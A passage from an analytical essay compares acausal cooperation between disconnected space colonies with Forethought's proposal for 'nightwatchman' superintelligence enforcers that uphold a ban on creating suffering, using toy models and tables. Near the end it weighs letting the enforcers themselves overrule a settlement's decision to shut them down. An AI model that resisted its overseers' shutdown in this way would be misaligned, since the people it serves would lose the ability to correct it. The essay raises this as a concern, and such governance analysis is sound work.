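Some agreement is possible if ρ is above about 0.26, but archivists will accept a complete ban only if ρ is above two-thirds. If ρ is 0.3, more than half of the violations would continue even under the terms most favorable to abolitionists.

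The ratio could also differ between the two sides, for instance if archivists think more alike than abolitionists do. A complete ban needs a ratio above two-thirds for archivists, but only above 0.1 for abolitionists, because they gain so much from it. Getting archivists to see abolitionists as similar reasoners would therefore help the ban more than the reverse.

Unequal numbers have a similar effect. If archivists outnumber abolitionists four to one, a complete ban makes archivists worse off even when ρ is 1. Archivists could still gain by giving up less than 37.5% of their violations, and abolitionists would gain if archivists gave up more than 2.5%. If the terms are adjustable, a shortage of partners therefore reduces how many violations a bargain can prevent, but a bargain is still possible.

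### How long correlation might last

Nobody can say how fast offshoots would grow apart, but a simple model shows how the speed would matter. Suppose the correlation between differently valued offshoots starts at 0.9 and halves over every period *H*, while the correlation between like-valued offshoots stays at 0.9. After a time *t*, the first correlation is

$$r_d(t) = 0.9 \times 2^{-t/H}.$$

With a loss of 1 and a gain of 3, the exchange stops being worthwhile when *r*_d falls to 0.3. This is a third of its starting value, so the fall takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, half-lives.

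If the half-life is 10 million years, the exchange lasts about 16 million years, barely longer than it takes to send a message to NGC 300 and get an answer. Neighboring galaxy groups lose contact after about 150 billion years. For the exchange to last that long, the half-life would have to be about 95 billion years, nearly seven times the present age of the universe.

Increasing the gain from the exchange prolongs it only a little. The exchange lasts 3.3 half-lives if the gain is 10 times the sacrifice, and 10 half-lives if the gain is 1,000 times the sacrifice.

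This pessimism assumes that offshoots with the same values stay as closely correlated as ever. If their correlation instead halves as fast as the correlation between offshoots with different values, the ratio of the two stays at 1, and the exchange remains worthwhile until the correlations are too small to matter even when summed over all offshoots. With a loss of 1, a gain of 3 and a million offshoots of each kind, that takes about 21 half-lives instead of 1.6. In that case, offshoots could become very different from each other and still have reason to cooperate.

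The correlation might also level off instead of falling towards zero. If some ways of reasoning are objectively correct, or if societies that reason well tend to outlast the others, offshoots may keep rediscovering the same methods. A correlation that stayed above 0.3 would sustain the exchange indefinitely. But drift might be sudden, and then a half-life would not describe it. For example, a single revolution could replace an offshoot's way of making decisions within a generation.

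### Does correlation follow values?

While offshoots still share the founders' hatred of suffering, they keep the ban for that reason, and an acausal argument adds almost nothing. Offshoots that have lost this conviction need the argument, but by then their choices may no longer be evidence about what offshoots that still care choose.

Finnveden's formula can put invented numbers on this. Dividing the bar with ECL by the bar without it gives the factor by which ECL raises the importance of helping others' values:

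$$1 + \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

| Condition of the offshoots | Overlap in values (*f*) | Relative correlation (*b*/*a*) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the founding | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Values have partly drifted | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Values have drifted, reasoning much less | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Both have drifted | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.2 |

ECL makes a large difference only in the third row, where offshoots still reason alike but want different things. If no offshoot could stay that way for long, ECL would matter little to the ban.

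Oesterheld thinks that agents' values can vary independently of how they make decisions. If sharing a decision theory is enough to correlate two agents' choices, an archivist and an abolitionist could keep cooperating as long as both accepted EDT.

*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* disputes this. The people whose choices are correlated with Alice's would be a fair sample of everyone who cooperates acausally only if what makes agents decide alike had little to do with what gives them their values. The essay calls this implausible, using an analogy from biology. Two animals that look and behave the same usually have a common ancestor, and less often are unrelated species that evolved the same form. By analogy, someone who decides as Alice does probably has a similar background, and so probably similar values.

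Even if some of Alice's counterparts want different things, the essay argues, they would be an unrepresentative group, because their values would have to be compatible with reasoning almost exactly like hers. She couldn't discover those values by asking what acausal cooperators in general want, and simulating her counterparts accurately enough to find out would take more resources than she could hope to gain. The essay concludes that she should act as if ECL changed nothing until there is better evidence. Its author warns that he states his views there more strongly than he holds them.

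This objection is weaker against offshoots in one respect. Their common ancestor can explain why they think alike, without any unlikely convergence. But the founders passed on their values along with their way of thinking, so if A has lost those values, it has more reason to suspect that it has lost the way of thinking too.

DiGiovanni makes a similar case in an essay that the Center on Long-Term Risk dates to December 2025. Versions of it go back to 2023, and when he shared it on LessWrong, he wrote that it "basically holds up". On his model of decision-making, in which correlation plausibly follows shared values, ECL may give no practical guidance to humans or early AI systems, and probably gives none to advanced superintelligences. If he is right, an offshoot couldn't expect to avoid the problem by becoming wiser.

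The disagreement is partly about quantity. Let *w* be the share of the correlation between like-valued offshoots that exists only because they have the same values. The correlation between differently valued offshoots is what remains:

$$r_d = (1-w)\,r_s.$$

The exchange is then worthwhile, with equal numbers in each group, when

$$w < 1 - \frac{c}{g}.$$

If the gain is three times the loss, *w* has to be below two-thirds, and if it is ten times the loss, *w* only has to be below 90%. Oesterheld's reply is in effect that *w* is small, while DiGiovanni's model implies that it is large. An exchange could still be worthwhile with a fairly large *w* if the gain were large enough, but for archivists who gained only slightly from libraries, *w* would have to be nearly as small as Oesterheld's reply implies.

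Most of this dispute doesn't affect profiteers, because one profiteer's choice is good evidence about another's even if correlation depends heavily on similar values. The acausal case for the ban is therefore stronger among offshoots that have all kept a weakened dislike of suffering than between those that still hate it and those that have become indifferent.

### The double decrease

An offshoot that doubts whether the others are similar enough can still cooperate partially. In Treutlein's model, such doubts act like a lower probability of meeting a suitable partner, so they can reduce the exchange without ending it.

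In his example with square-root returns, let *s* be the weight that an offshoot gives to others of its own type, and *d* the weight it gives to others of a different type. Each weight combines how common the type is with how likely its members are to reason similarly. If both types have equal resources and the same pair of weights, the best symmetrical agreement is for each to spend a share *y* on the other's goals, choosing *y* to maximize

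$$s\sqrt{1-y} + d\sqrt{y}.$$

The best share and the resulting gain over no trade are

$$y = \frac{d^2}{s^2+d^2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \sqrt{1+\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)^2} - 1.$$

The gain again depends only on the ratio *d*/*s*. When this ratio is small, the gain is close to half the ratio's square, so halving the ratio cuts the gain to about a quarter. Treutlein, following Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease", because each type gives less and expects less in return.

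Logarithmic returns are kinder, because the first few units spent on a neglected goal achieve so much. The table compares the square-root case with an example in which each offshoot has 1,000 units and *r* units spent on a goal are worth ln(1 + *r*):

| Weight on the other type relative to one's own (*d*/*s*) | Square root: share given | Square root: gain | Logarithmic: share given | Logarithmic: gain |
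|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 80% |
| 1/3 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 1/7 | 2% | 1% | 12% | 8% |
| 1/15 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 6% | 3% |

The second row has the same ratio as correlations of 0.3 and 0.9. With a fixed loss of 1 and a gain of 3, an archivist stopped taking part at that ratio. With divisible resources, the archivist still takes part but gives up only a tenth of them, or a quarter if returns are logarithmic.

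The effect on the ban depends on how much archivists rely on tormented minds. If these minds are a small and easily replaced part of an archivist's projects, a tenth of its resources might be enough to end their use entirely. If most of its archives run on them, the archivist would end only the least valuable uses. A compromise over divisible resources can survive growing doubts about similarity, but it may end up preventing very little suffering.

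Whether returns diminish depends on the goal. Abolitionists probably face steeply diminishing returns at home, since eliminating the last traces of suffering would be much harder than eliminating the worst of it. That makes them good partners, because they have resources to spare once the easy work is done. An archivist that wants a library in every region gains about as much from the thousandth library as from the first.

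### Correlations nobody can check

Under EDT, the correlation in these thresholds is a feature of A's own beliefs, not a fact that A could measure with better instruments. EDT relies on conditional credences, which are how confident someone is of one thing given another. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who distinguishes these credences from statistical correlations, which are relative frequencies.

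Two offshoots can therefore disagree about a correlation without either being demonstrably wrong. Suppose an archivist puts its correlation with abolitionists at 0.4, an abolitionist puts its correlation with archivists at 0.2, and each needs at least 0.3 to cooperate. The archivist then gives up its tormented minds, but the abolitionist doesn't cooperate and keeps no library. Even if they could compare their choices afterwards, they would learn only what each did, and could still disagree about what the abolitionist would have done if the archivist had chosen differently.

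Most false beliefs eventually cause trouble for the people who hold them, as when an arithmetic error makes a bridge collapse. But an offshoot that misjudges its correlation with a civilization beyond the horizon will never suffer a setback that reveals the mistake. Offshoots could thus come to agree about all of physics and mathematics while their ways of estimating each other's choices drifted apart indefinitely.

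An evidentialist can answer that A has to act on some estimate of the correlation, and that zero is an estimate too. That is true, but it doesn't bring two offshoots' estimates closer together. The founders could try to bring them closer by teaching every offshoot the same method of estimating. Offshoots still in contact could test the method by independently answering the same hypothetical dilemmas and comparing their answers. This would show how often offshoots with the same values decide alike, and how often those with different values do. But the offshoots tested would be neighbors answering questions with nothing at stake, and A would have to judge how far the results applied to strangers a billion years later.

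*Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium*, a 2023 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and several colleagues, studies programs that are told how similar they are before they play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives this information as a single number, whereas the programs in Tennenholtz's model needed each other's full text. A program can then cooperate if the two are similar enough and defect otherwise. If both programs do this, neither has a reason to switch to always defecting, because the switch would make the two less similar and the other program would respond by defecting.

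The reasoning is causal, so even offshoots that accept CDT could follow it, and the reading wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose an offshoot gains 1 unit by breaking the ban and loses 10 if the other breaks it. Switching to breaking the ban would leave it worse off in expectation if the switch made the other more than 10 percentage points more likely to break the ban. But the reading, like a copy of the founding code, would go out of date once the offshoots were causally disconnected.

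## Acausal cooperation compared with enforcement

An enforcer can hold an offshoot to the ban whatever that offshoot values and however it makes decisions. Correlated reasoning can restrain only offshoots that care what happens elsewhere and think enough like the others. However, some of the tasks involved in enforcement don't need an enforcer.

### What enforcement does

*Arms control verification* (Vignard, Dahlman and colleagues, 2010) lists three aims for checking on members of an arms treaty: to detect breaches, to deter members who might commit them, and to build confidence among the rest. It adds that detection isn't enough without clear and certain consequences. For a ban on creating suffering, the consequences should include stopping the violation and rescuing its victims.

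| Function | Acausal cooperation | A working local enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Detect violations | No | Yes, in its own settlement |
| Deter the tempted | Partly: it gives some of them a reason to refrain | Yes |
| Stop the undeterred | No | Yes |
| Rescue victims | No | Yes, if its code includes this |
| Assure others of compliance | Partly: an offshoot's own restraint makes it more confident of theirs | Partly: others know how reliable the device was when it left |

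If B breaks the ban, A won't learn of it by reasoning. Acausal cooperation therefore completely fails the test Ambassador Paul Nitze described to the US Senate, that verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit.

Acausal cooperation can partly replace enforcement as a deterrent. A profiteer, which objects to distant suffering but gains from causing it at home, may refrain because breaking the ban would be evidence that other profiteers break it too. No one has to impose a penalty. But a homebody, which cares only about its own region, has no reason to mind what happens elsewhere. Even an unreliable enforcer could deter it. Vignard and colleagues quote General John Shalikashvili's review of the nuclear test ban treaty, which found that monitoring deters cheats well beyond the range where detection is certain, because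 they can't be sure of escaping.

However, cooperation is better than enforcement for offshoots that are tempted to break the ban. The archivist in the earlier trade gained by keeping the ban because it got a library in return, whereas an enforcer would stop its violations without compensating it.

Once an offshoot has started tormenting minds, nothing that other offshoots decide can stop it or help the victims. Even if acausal reasoning persuaded all but one offshoot in a million not to create suffering, the victims in that one would be no better off.

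Acausal cooperation gives A some assurance, since keeping the ban makes A more confident that B keeps it too, but this confidence comes from A's own conduct and A can never check whether it is right. States sometimes accept a ban without verification. In 2010, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention had no verification system. A member that suspected a breach could only complain to the UN Security Council, and disconnected offshoots have no equivalent body.

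### A local enforcer on every probe

Forethought's proposal, published on August 26, 2026, is that every probe leaving the solar system would carry a "nightwatchman", an artificial superintelligence that would enforce a short universal code. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people, property and contracts. Forethought developed the idea from a passing suggestion in a supplement to *AI 2040*, and notes that others had proposed similar things.

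The enforcer lets no probe leave a settlement without a copy of the enforcer on board. If the first probes carry copies, so will all later ones. The copies would enforce the founders' code, including the ban, even in the outermost offshoots, which may have lost the founders' values entirely.

To enforce the ban, the enforcer has to remain stronger than anyone else in the settlement. It therefore monitors industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligences, which must be either aligned with it or unable to interfere. A settlement founded without an enforcer might outrun or overpower one that arrived later, so Forethought suggests holding back the first dangerous probes until the enforcer's design is ready. Slow probes and probes that can't copy themselves could go earlier.

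The code forbids three things: violating others' property rights, destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering. (It may be physically possible to destroy the universe by triggering vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all particles in its path.) The enforcer would also apply any limits on wasteful races for resources. It might collect taxes for public goods, and would accept amendments to the code from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote. The settlement would govern itself in everything else.

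Forethought also suggests that people in different star systems could ask their enforcers to monitor and enforce contracts between them. This could replace some acausal trade. While an abolitionist and an archivist were still in contact, they could sign a contract in which the abolitionist keeps a library and the archivist keeps the ban. Each side's enforcer could hold that side to the contract after the two were causally disconnected. Neither side would need to resemble the other or predict the other's behavior, but both enforcers would have to keep running.

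Forethought wants enforcers to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilizations and the whole future, is well below one. If a billion galaxies each had a million inhabited systems, the chance of failure per system would have to be well below one in 10¹⁵. Nobody can build anything that reliable today, though Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software will eventually make it possible.

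That standard makes sense for vacuum decay, since a single failure could destroy everyone. But Forethought notes that the risk of suffering is fairly independent from one galaxy to the next, so if an enforcer fails in one settlement, the others remain protected. An enforcer far too unreliable to prevent vacuum decay could still prevent most suffering.

### What the enforcer would cost

Installing enforcers everywhere could lock in a bad code. A code that forbids too much and is hard to amend could end moral progress, while one that forbids too little or is easy to amend would let rogue settlements get around it. It is also unclear how the ban applies in some cases, such as filling an empty planet with wild animals. Enforcers would apply the founders' answer everywhere, even where it was wrong, whereas acausal cooperation would leave each offshoot to interpret such cases for itself.

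A flaw in the design could also disable every enforcer at once. Forethought considers using several designs, but points out that this raises the chance that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, and 1,000 offshoots would break the ban if their enforcers failed. With one design, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 violators. With ten designs, each used in 100 of these offshoots, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one fails, but each failure produces only 100 violators. The expected number is 10 either way. A single design is therefore safer against vacuum decay, where any failure is fatal. For suffering, using several designs leaves the expected number of violators unchanged and makes it very unlikely that every enforcer fails.

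Enforcing the ban would probably require watching more than the large industrial facilities that Forethought hopes would be enough, because the founders' ban forbids torturing even one mind, while Forethought's code forbids *astronomical* suffering. In arms control, as Vignard and colleagues explain, inspectors can fairly easily confirm that a declared site contains what its owner says, but they have much more difficulty establishing that there are no undeclared sites. An enforcer looking for a single tormented mind might have to inspect every computer able to run one. Founders who wanted less intrusive surveillance would have to accept that it would miss small violations.

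Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the enforcer would stick to its narrow code. Acausal cooperation doesn't need such guarantees because it gives no one power over anyone else.

### How many violators would remain

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 offshoots, 9,000 keep the ban because of their own values, 800 keep it only for acausal reasons, and 200 break it. Without acausal cooperation or enforcement, the 800 would break it too, making 1,000 violations. If local enforcers fail to prevent 1% of these, 10 remain, compared with 200 under acausal cooperation alone.

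| Arrangement | Violators |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 |
| Acausal cooperation only | 200 |
| Local enforcers only | 10 |
| Both | 2 |

Enforcers do better than cooperation as long as they fail in fewer than 20% of cases. If both are used, cooperation covers most of the enforcers' failures, because only 2 of the 10 offshoots with failed enforcers would be among the 200. But enforcers also impose surveillance on the 9,000 offshoots that don't need it. The figure of 800 may be too high, because Treutlein shows that a group of cooperators can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise.

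Counting violators also treats them as equally bad, which they may not be. Among people, a small minority commits most violent crime. *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime* covers convictions in a Swedish cohort between 1973 and 2004. Offenders with at least three violent convictions were 26% of violent offenders but had 63% of the convictions, about five times as many per person as the rest. *Pareto in Prison* cites earlier research in which about 6% of the males studied accounted for more than half of all offenses. Civilizations may not follow the same pattern, but the Swedish ratio gives a sense of how much such differences could matter.

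Let each of the 800 create one unit of suffering if it breaks the ban, and let each of the 200 create more:

| Suffering per violator among the 200 | Total with neither | Left by cooperation | Left by enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 10 (1%) |
| 5 | 1,800 | 1,000 (56%) | 18 (1%) |
| 100 | 20,800 | 20,000 (96%) | 208 (1%) |

If the 200 who don't cooperate would each cause a hundred times as much suffering as each of the others, cooperation still stops four-fifths of the would-be violators but prevents only about 4% of the suffering.

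There are two reasons to expect the worst violators to be among the 200. A profiteer dislikes the suffering it causes and so has some reason to limit it, whereas a homebody can be indifferent. The argument from correlation also fails first for the offshoots that have most to gain from breaking the ban, and these might well run the largest operations. But archivists are indifferent to suffering too, and some of them might have been among the worst violators if they hadn't wanted libraries. If each of the 800 would have caused five times as much suffering as each of the 200, cooperation would leave less than 5% of the total.

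The worst violators might also be the best at defeating enforcers. If enforcers failed in 3% of the 200 cases and 0.5% of the 800, there would still be 10 violators. Because each of the 200 creates a hundred times as much suffering as each of the rest, these 10 would create 604 units of suffering instead of 208. That is almost three times as much, but still far less than the 20,000 units that would remain under cooperation.

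### Keeping the enforcer after contact ends

Forethought suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once all reachable systems are settled, and ideally once galaxies are causally disconnected. Vacuum decay in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest. Most lives might be lived after that point, so only a small fraction would ever be under surveillance. Forethought concedes that this would not prevent suffering risks. An offshoot could still torment minds within its own galaxy.

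Acausal reasoning might give offshoots a reason to leave their enforcers on. This is an inference from Forethought's proposal and the case for correlated choice, and Forethought doesn't discuss it. Suppose each offshoot gets one chance to switch its enforcer off when it becomes disconnected, and the switch stops working if it declines. Offshoots with the same device then face almost the same question with the same two options, which makes it much easier to decide which of their acts correspond. They also need to think alike only when they make the decision, because an enforcer left on will keep working however much they diverge later.

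The choice also makes the abolitionists' conduct more informative. Keeping the ban requires no sacrifice from them, but keeping the enforcer does, because nobody enjoys being watched.

Take an offshoot, A, that hates suffering but thinks there is a 10% chance that its descendants will break the ban. It counts a violation as a loss of 10, and the enforcer would prevent 99% of violations. The protection is therefore worth

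$$P = 0.1 \times 0.99 \times 10 = 0.99.$$

If A counts the burden of surveillance as *W* = 3 and considers only its own region, it should switch the enforcer off. But 8,999 other offshoots also hate suffering and have the same device and the same chance of drifting. A gains another 0.99 for each one that keeps its enforcer on. Under evidential decision theory, an average correlation of just over 0.0002 between A's choice and theirs is enough for A to keep its own enforcer on. Under causal decision theory, A should still switch it off.

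This calculation assumes that A minds suffering everywhere but surveillance only at home. Let *h* be how much A minds surveillance elsewhere compared with surveillance at home, from 0 to 1, and let *R* be the sum of its correlations with the others. A should keep its enforcer if

$$(P - W) + (P - hW)\,R > 0.$$

If *h* is 0.3, the average correlation has to be about 0.0025, roughly eleven times as high as before. If *h* is above 0.33, the second bracket is negative and positive correlation doesn't help. A then thinks every other offshoot would also be better off without its enforcer, so evidence that they will keep theirs is bad news. An offshoot that objects to surveillance on principle, wherever it happens, will probably have an *h* above 0.33.

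### An offshoot that wants the enforcer gone

A homebody with the same switch turns the enforcer off. It gains 4 by breaking the ban and also escapes surveillance, and it doesn't care what its choice indicates about distant offshoots.

An archivist is harder to persuade once surveillance counts as a loss of 3. It already gives up 4 by keeping the ban, so a single library worth 6 would no longer make up for its total loss of 7. A profiteer gives up only 1 by keeping the ban voluntarily, but 4 by keeping the enforcer, so it may prefer to promise restraint without an enforcer and stay free to change its mind.

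Of the 10,000 offshoots, 200 will switch off their enforcers and break the ban even if all the others keep theirs. That is the same number of violators as with acausal cooperation alone. But if a tenth of the other 9,800 later wanted to break the ban and no argument could stop them, enforcers would cut the number of new violators from 980 to about 10, and the total from 1,180 to about 210. Correlated reasoning can therefore help offshoots that still support the ban protect it from their own descendants, but it can't impose the ban on an offshoot that has already rejected it.

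The founders could prevent all 200 from switching off by leaving out the switch. The enforcers would then keep running whether or not anyone's choices were correlated, and the founders would have made the decision to keep them. But if the switch stayed available forever, and an offshoot reconsidered every million years with a 1% chance of switching the enforcer off each time, the enforcer would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 million years and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion.

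The enforcers could decide instead. Exact copies of the same software, protected from errors, would probably stay far more alike than the societies around them, so one enforcer's choice would be excellent evidence about the others'. But an enforcer that can overrule its settlement's decision to shut it down has a lot of discretion, and Forethought supports enforcers only if their powers are narrow and guaranteed. If the enforcers' shared judgment was bad, they would all make the same mistake.

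### Surveillance for most of history

One of Forethought's main reassurances about surveillance is that few people need to live under it. Keeping the enforcers running after disconnection removes that reassurance, because if most lives come after disconnection, most people who ever live would be watched. The number of potential victims also grows, so the protection may still justify the surveillance. But a mistake about the harm of surveillance or the need for protection would affect most of history.

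The code would also be harder to correct. Forethought notes that distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages from the center. After that, either each offshoot amends its own code, which would let a homebody delete the ban, or nobody amends it. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that the unamended code contains an error that A counts as a loss of 20. The expected loss is 1, slightly more than the 0.99 that the enforcer's protection is worth. Correlation gives A no reason to ignore this loss, because the other offshoots have the same code, and A's keeping a bad code is evidence that they are keeping it too.

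A lighter enforcer might be easier to justify. Once galaxies are disconnected, rules against attacking or robbing distant galaxies serve no purpose, though neighbors within a galaxy group may still need protection from each other. Forethought already allows for stricter surveillance against some harms than others. For suffering, an enforcer that looked only for large operations and missed a tenth of violators would leave 100 of the original 1,000, half as many as cooperation alone would leave. A would value this protection at 0.9, so if the lighter enforcer reduced the burden of surveillance from 3 to 0.5, A would have reason to keep it for the sake of its own region, whatever the other offshoots did.
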